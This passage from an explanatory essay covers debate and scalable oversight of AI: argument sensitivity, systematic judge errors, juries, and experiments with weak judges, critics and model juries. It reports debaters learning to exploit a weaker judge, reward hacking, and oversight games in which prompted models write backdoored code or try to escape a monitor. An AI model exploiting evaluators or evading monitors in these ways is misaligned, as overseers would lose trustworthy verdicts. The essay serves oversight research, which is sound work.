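If Alice says that 66 papers support a claim, but there is actually no majority, then at most 49 do. At least 17 of her 66 must be wrong, so Bob has at least about a 26% chance of finding a wrong one by picking at random. If she says that 50 papers support it, a single wrong one could overturn the majority, and Bob might have only a 2% chance of picking it at random. He can then object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error, and Alice loses immediately.

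The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, or ρ. Whenever the conclusion is false, the best way of picking a part at random has at least a 1/ρ chance of finding a false one. In the case with 66 papers, ρ is about 3.9, and in the case with 50 papers, it is 50. Bob can calculate ρ and how often to pick each part from the structure of the argument alone.

The debate may continue into the paper Bob picks, where Alice splits her claim about it into further parts. After d levels, the chance of ending at a false statement is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so 293 debates give at least a 99% chance of catching a false claim. If every claim had 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 statements.

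This guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But an honest Alice still loses if her claim rests on 50 of the 99 papers. She also loses if she splits a proof into 100 steps that all have to be right, since ρ is then 100. Li and colleagues prove that this can't be avoided while human judgement remains a black box. Any protocol then needs at least on the order of ρ^d queries to that judgement, including those in which debaters predict what people would say. Barnes and Christiano had already written in 2020 that debate might work only for arguments that are short or can survive a few errors.

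Mathematical proofs are fragile in this sense, but a proof assistant can check them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest using formal proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the empirical parts. This approach doesn't cover fragile arguments that nobody can formalise, such as a legal case that depends on every link in a chain of testimony.

### When the judge gets the last step wrong

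All these protocols end with the judge deciding a small question, and the judge may get it wrong. Because a debater can choose which step the judge decides, the risk of a wrong verdict can be higher than the judge's average error rate. Suppose Alice honestly writes out 1,000 correct steps, and the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. If Bob can predict the judge's mistakes, he needs only one such step to win. The chance that the judge would accept all 1,000 steps is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A judge who is right about 99% of steps could therefore decide almost every such debate wrongly.

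The theorems exclude systematic error by the judge by definition, because they count as correct whatever answer follows from the judge's verdicts. Irving describes debate as a way to speed up a large computation made of human judgements. If people are systematically biased, that computation can go wrong whatever the rules of debate are. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists good human input as a separate requirement, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments. The 2023 protocol can handle raters who disagree at random, but the paper leaves open what happens when the verdict on some questions is consistently wrong.

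There are good reasons to expect judges to make consistent errors. Irving and colleagues mention belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw, and cites evidence that even trained judges make errors in statistical reasoning. Training can make the problem worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. Training debaters to win would similarly favour mistakes that judges are unlikely to notice.

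The judge may also be wrong about how steps combine. If 40 of Alice's 66 papers analyse the same data, each may be sound, but together they are much weaker evidence than 40 separate studies. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says existing protocols have no good way to combine such correlated evidence.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) explores assuming a limit on the judge's errors and designing a protocol that tolerates them. Wei Dai objected in a comment that nobody can test the assumed error rate on questions whose answers can't be independently known. One could measure it on questions with known answers, but would then have to assume that people are equally reliable on the others.

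Irving and colleagues also suggest taking a majority vote of several judges chosen at random. In the 1,000-step example, a jury of five whose members make independent mistakes would wrongly reject a given step only about once in 100,000 times. The chance that Bob has no step to exploit rises from 1 in 23,000 to 99%. If all five make the same mistakes, the jury is no better than one judge. A jury can even be worse than one judge on a step that most people get wrong. If 60% of people get it wrong, a single random judge is right 40% of the time, but a majority of 11 is right only 25% of the time. A jury therefore helps if its members make different mistakes, and even then Bob will look for steps that most of them get wrong.

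### Steps that use an unfamiliar concept

The last step may also involve an idea the judge doesn't have, but the judge can still reach a correct verdict. Suppose the coin predictor acts as judge and is now able to check whether two neighbouring flips match. Alice claims that a record of a million flips alternates throughout. No hypothesis in the predictor's class describes such a source, but if the claim is false, Bob can point to two neighbouring flips that are the same. If he can't, the judge should accept the claim. Without the new ability, the predictor would see only the number of heads, and no debate could help it judge the claim.

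Irving and colleagues give a mathematical example. The debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can still see that she is wrong, because the conclusion follows from the form of the premises. Alice can't then reject a premise, because she began by identifying the conclusion as the first mistake.

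The judge here relies on premises that it can't check and that neither debater disputes. That is reasonable if at least one debater would have exposed a false premise, but not if both share the same error or gain from leaving it unchallenged. Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. They suggest using the same network for both. Two copies of one network are evenly matched, but they are likely to miss the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a premise is true.

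Checking the form of an argument also works only for concepts with explicit rules. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people routinely use concepts nobody can formalise. Barnes and Christiano add that experts often trust such concepts from long experience rather than from an argument they could repeat. An expert may be justified in being 90% sure of an answer without being able to write a supporting argument that a layperson could check. Translating the expert's reasons into the judge's terms can produce an argument so long that even the expert can't find the mistakes in it, which brings back the problem of obfuscation.

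For questions that remain out of reach, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend that admission. For example, Alice might say that a board game is too long to settle in a debate of 100 moves. Bob can refute her by forcing a win within 100 moves, and if he fails, the judge has a reason to leave the question open. But debate would be useless if a debater could always win by arguing that nobody can know anything for certain. It is easy to see when debaters plead ignorance too often, but harder to notice when one should have done so and the opponent couldn't show it.

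## Experiments with weak judges and stronger models

The theory of debate describes what a reliable judge could conclude from skilled debaters. To test how well real judges do, an experimenter needs questions that the judges can't answer alone, and known answers to score their verdicts against. The usual arrangement is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra described in 2021. A non-expert evaluates a capable model's output, and the experimenter scores that evaluation against an expert's answers, which the non-expert doesn't see.

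### Making a judge weaker than its source

One method is to hide a text from the judge. Many experiments use QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, and let only the debaters read the passage. The experimenter then knows exactly what the judge is missing, and any person or model can be the judge. But the judge lacks only information. It could understand the passage, so a debater may be able to settle the question by quoting one sentence. A much stronger model would also have an advantage over its judge in reasoning, general knowledge and persuasion.

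Using a smaller or older model as the judge creates a broader gap between the judge and the stronger model, and experiments with models are cheap to repeat. However, the answers may already be in the judge's training data, or the judge may be too weak to follow the argument. Non-expert people are closest to the evaluators that matter in practice, but they are expensive and start with different beliefs about the topic.

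Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ask each judge for an answer before and after the argument to separate what the judge already knew from what it learned.

### Early results

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the passage from human judges and found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single source argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of experiment with language models as debaters. Debate helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

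Kenton and colleagues (2024) included tasks in mathematics, coding and logic in which the judge sees everything the debaters see. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate also helps less on reading questions when the judge can see the passage. Some of the earlier gains probably came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, rather than from the judge getting better at checking arguments.

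Burns and colleagues (2023) tested a different use for a weak evaluator. A small model labels examples, and a larger model trains on those labels, including the wrong ones. The larger model can become more accurate than the small one, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They explain that the larger model already has the relevant knowledge and the labels only draw it out.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated this experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The larger models averaged 75.1% accuracy before training. The smaller models, which acted as teachers, had already trained on correct labels for each task and averaged 79.2%, so they were initially more accurate than the larger ones. After training on the teachers' labels, the larger models reached 82.5%, compared with 86.3% after training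 on correct labels.

The larger models avoided many of their teachers' mistakes. On questions that the teacher got wrong but a student trained on correct labels would have got right, the teacher's student was right 71.9% of the time. Students also learned things from their teachers that they couldn't learn from correct labels. On questions that the teacher got right but a student trained on correct labels would have got wrong, the teacher's student was right 42.2% of the time. Students gained most on tasks where their errors differed most from the teacher's.

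### Debate with 507 human judges

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the country paid for research into such flights and then decided they weren't viable.

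In debate, two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements over three rounds. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one statement, which could be the false one, and the judge could ask it questions. About half of the study's 507 judges began with a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The judges took part in five experiments, three of which had no discussion between judges.

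| Experiment | Judges | Right before | Right after | Changed to right | Changed to wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | 57 to 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 58 to 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 | 11 | 53 to 57 |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant on the same question but not on related questions. Consultancy made judges much more confident but no more accurate, so a judge's sense of having learned something from a single source is unreliable.

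The result for debate is encouraging but modest. Well under half of the 92 judges were right before the debate, and 53 were right after it. Coin flips would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Judges who began with a false general belief improved from 20% to 44% accuracy, which is still worse than guessing. The study is therefore better evidence that debate corrects some people who are wrong than that it makes them reliable.

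Confidence was more useful after a debate. In a larger group that included judges from the discussion experiments, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An evaluator could use this difference by declining to answer when its confidence is low.

### Model judges and planted beliefs

When models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop could be due to chance, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small model Gemma-3-4B. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models had probably seen most of the facts in training, so they had little to gain.

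The researchers used the system prompt to give model judges true or false general beliefs, so that some would start out wrong. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had a false belief, debate raised its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%. But debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards whichever belief it had been given, so its gains with true beliefs and losses with false ones nearly cancelled out. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told the judge both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that didn't change its mind may only have been following the first instruction.

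### Juries

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They put human judges who had read the same debate into groups of three. The majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%.

Most of this improvement came from the debate. Across the experiments that supplied these judges, about 59% of individuals were right after reading the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, so voting added about as much as expected from simple averaging. Talking in small groups for up to ten minutes did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

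For models, the make-up of the jury mattered more than its size. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no reliable difference. But discussion among seven judges from several models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

One reason is that judges tend to give in to the majority. In seven-judge juries made of copies of one model, judges in the minority changed from right to wrong 16.5% of the time and from wrong to right only 8.6% of the time. In mixed juries, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed juries also gave each judge a different demographic persona, so we can't tell whether the models or the personas caused the difference.

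### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied debate as a way to label answers for training. A developer can train a model by rewarding answers that a judge marks as right, but each wrong answer the judge accepts trains the model to repeat the mistake. In their experiment, a strong model proposes a solution and argues for it. A critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether to agree and gives its reasons. Neither copy has to argue for an answer it didn't choose. A weaker model then labels the solution right or wrong. The researchers compare this setup with consultancy, which has no critic.

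The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The judge could see the problem and the proposed solution. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies right and wrong solutions. The table also shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves instead of summarising what the others said.

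| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from critic, in points | Checked without critic | Checked with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

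The first row gives a range because the gain depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. The last two gains are indistinguishable from zero.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions failed in the last two pairings, so the experiment can't separate their effects. With only five pairings, the explanation is still a hypothesis.

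Where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions. For example, a critic might point to an input on which a program fails, and the judge can then work through it. The critic's opening statement produced almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

In these pairings, the judge's score with a critic was within three points of the critic's own. A judge that copied the critic would have done about as well. Checking should matter more when a critic is trying to mislead, but the critics here were free to take the side they thought was right.

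Training gives debaters a reason to look for whatever persuades the judge. When Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker model as judge, accuracy in mathematics improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The most direct evidence for debate comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is calculated, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Carro and colleagues describe the study as the first evidence that training by debate reduces reward hacking compared with the standard method.

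### Letting the sources settle it

In debate, a weak judge chooses between two arguments, each designed to persuade. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the models cooperate instead. Two models that disagree look for the point on which their disagreement depends, which they call the crux. Each may then keep its answer or adopt the other's. After at most five rounds, the judge reads the discussion and gives a verdict.

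The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, answered about 20% correctly without help. With debate they averaged 49.2%, about the same as flipping a coin between the two answers. Disagreement resolution raised the average to 62.1%.

Always accepting the answer of the more accurate model in each pair would have done slightly better, averaging 64.6%, though an evaluator would need a record showing which model that was. The judge also contributed almost nothing to the verdicts, since GPT-4o-mini accepted the sources' answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they reached agreement. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the sources sometimes agree on the wrong answer, and they assume that the sources are generally trying to find the right one. The experiment therefore mainly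 tests how well two honest experts can resolve a disagreement.

The benefit also depends on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sources, the weakest judges did 6.3 percentage points better with cooperation than with debate, on average. The two stronger groups of judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. Accepting the sources' agreement helps a judge that can't evaluate their arguments, provided the sources are honest, but hurts one that can.

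### How oversight changes with the size of the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how an overseer's chances change as the model it oversees gets stronger. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11. Each model had a general rating, based on how often people preferred its answers to those of other models, and separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in four games:

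- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden opponent.
- In Debate, a judge picks between two debaters.
- In Backdoor Code, an overseer looks for a malicious change to a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story.

Straight lines fitted to these results give an estimated chance of successful oversight when the general gap is 400 points. The estimate is about one in ten for Wargames (9.4%) and Backdoor Code (10.0%), slightly higher for Mafia (13.5%), and about one in two for Debate (51.7%). The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge that guesses is right half the time.

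These estimates already allow for help from models of intermediate strength. A trusted model checks one that is slightly stronger, which then checks the next, and so on. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If each of three checks has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is only 51%.

These are rough numbers from simple games in which the models were prompted to misbehave, and the pattern differed between games. For example, more capable models were better at writing backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. In Debate, greater general ability improved judges but not debaters. These trends may not continue for models much stronger than the ones tested.

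### Judges that share the source's errors

A model that grades answers from its own knowledge will tend to accept any mistake it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues measured this effect with nine judges and 39 other models. They compared how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

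For example, if two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, by chance they would both be right on 64% and both be wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. The paper's measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

Every judge gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

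In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, the models in a jury of strong models will become less independent of one another. The study shows a correlation, and nobody has yet tested what happens when models' errors become less similar while their ability stays the same.

### How many human labels a judge can save

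An evaluator can correct for a biased judge if it has some reliable labels. Suppose a model judge grades 100,000 answers and human experts grade 1,000 of the same answers. The evaluator can measure how far the judge's grades are above or below the experts' on average, then subtract that difference from the judge's overall score.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method of combining its grades with expert labels can more than halve the number of expert labels needed, however many answers the judge grades.

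The reason is easiest to see with yes-or-no questions. Suppose the model and the judge each get 90% right. In the best case they make different mistakes, so the judge objects to all of the model's wrong answers, which are 10% of the total. But the judge also objects to another 10%, on which it is the one that is wrong. Only half of its objections are correct. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones, the judge can multiply the value of the expert labels by at most

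1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ² is 0.44, so 1,000 expert labels become as useful as 1,800. In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw expert labels become even twice as useful, and only when the best available models judged much weaker ones.

Without expert labels, a weak judge can rank models that are better than it in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and two models also get those 80 right. Of the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, model A answers 5 correctly and model B answers 15 correctly, so their true scores are 85 and 95. The judge marks any answer that differs from its own as wrong, so it scores A at 95 and B at 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when every model is right wherever the judge is right. Real models don't fit that condition exactly, but the researchers found that a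 judge with 79% accuracy ranked ten leading models badly out of order.

### When the judge cannot state the answer

In most of these experiments, the judge can state the correct answer, because it only has to choose between two statements, pick from several options, or say "right" or "wrong". The true hypothesis is in its class, and it lacks only the knowledge or computing power to identify it. The coin predictor is in a different position, because its list contains no true description of the alternating machine. Having a list of options also raises the judge's score, since even a judge that understands nothing gets about half of the two-way choices right by guessing.

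The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come somewhat closer. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid into the other. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5% of them on its own, so it often failed to think of the right rule. But once a critic suggested a rule, the judge could understand it and test it on the examples. The experiment shows that a weak judge can use a hypothesis it had not thought of, which is easier than using one it has no terms for.

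Several of the warnings apply at least as strongly to a judge that can't state the answer. Two models that lack the same concept are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether a source that has the concept is right. A judge that marks down every answer it wouldn't have given will penalise the answers that go beyond its understanding. The limit on how many expert labels a judge can save also still applies if somebody can eventually find out the truth for a sample of cases. Otherwise, the evaluator can't measure the judge's bias.

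The benefit from critics only partly carries over to outputs beyond the judge's hypothesis class. If a critic finds an input on which a program fails, the judge can tell that the program is incorrect without understanding its algorithm. If the critic finds nothing, the judge has to trust that the critic would have found any error.

The gains from revealing a hidden passage probably don't carry over to outputs beyond the judge's hypothesis class, because a quotation helps only a judge that understands it. Weak-to-strong training, at least in its present form, probably doesn't carry over either, because the weak teacher has to label the examples. If the coin predictor labelled sources for a stronger model, it would label the alternating machine "1/2". The student might know that the flips alternate, but training would reward it for saying "1/2". Confidence is also a less reliable guide for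 a judge whose hypothesis class excludes the truth, as it is for the coin predictor.

A closer experiment would need a judge that lacks a concept the experimenter has. One candidate is a language model trained only on texts written before 1890, when nobody knew about radioactivity. A modern model could give it the true claim that a rock's age can be calculated from how much of its uranium has turned into lead, or the false claim that it can be calculated from how much of its iron has turned into copper. The judge would have no theory under which either claim could be true.

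The experimenter could then vary the help the judge gets. Some judges would get only the claim, others a debate, and others a neutral textbook explanation of radioactivity. The textbook group would show whether judges struggle because they lack the concept or because they have trouble applying it. A fourth group would get no explanation but could check the source's predictions against laboratory results. Some questions should be open-ended, and others should offer a list of answers that includes "none of these" and sometimes omits the correct one.

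The important measure is how much more often the judge accepts true claims than equally sophisticated false ones. If explanations raise both acceptance rates by the same amount, the judge accepts more claims but is no better at telling true ones from false ones.

Later texts might slip into such a judge's training data, and a model trained on so little writing might reason badly about everything. The experimenter would therefore need control questions about ideas familiar in 1890. An experiment with human judges might instead use an invented game with an unfamiliar kind of rule, though it is harder to be sure which concepts a person lacks.
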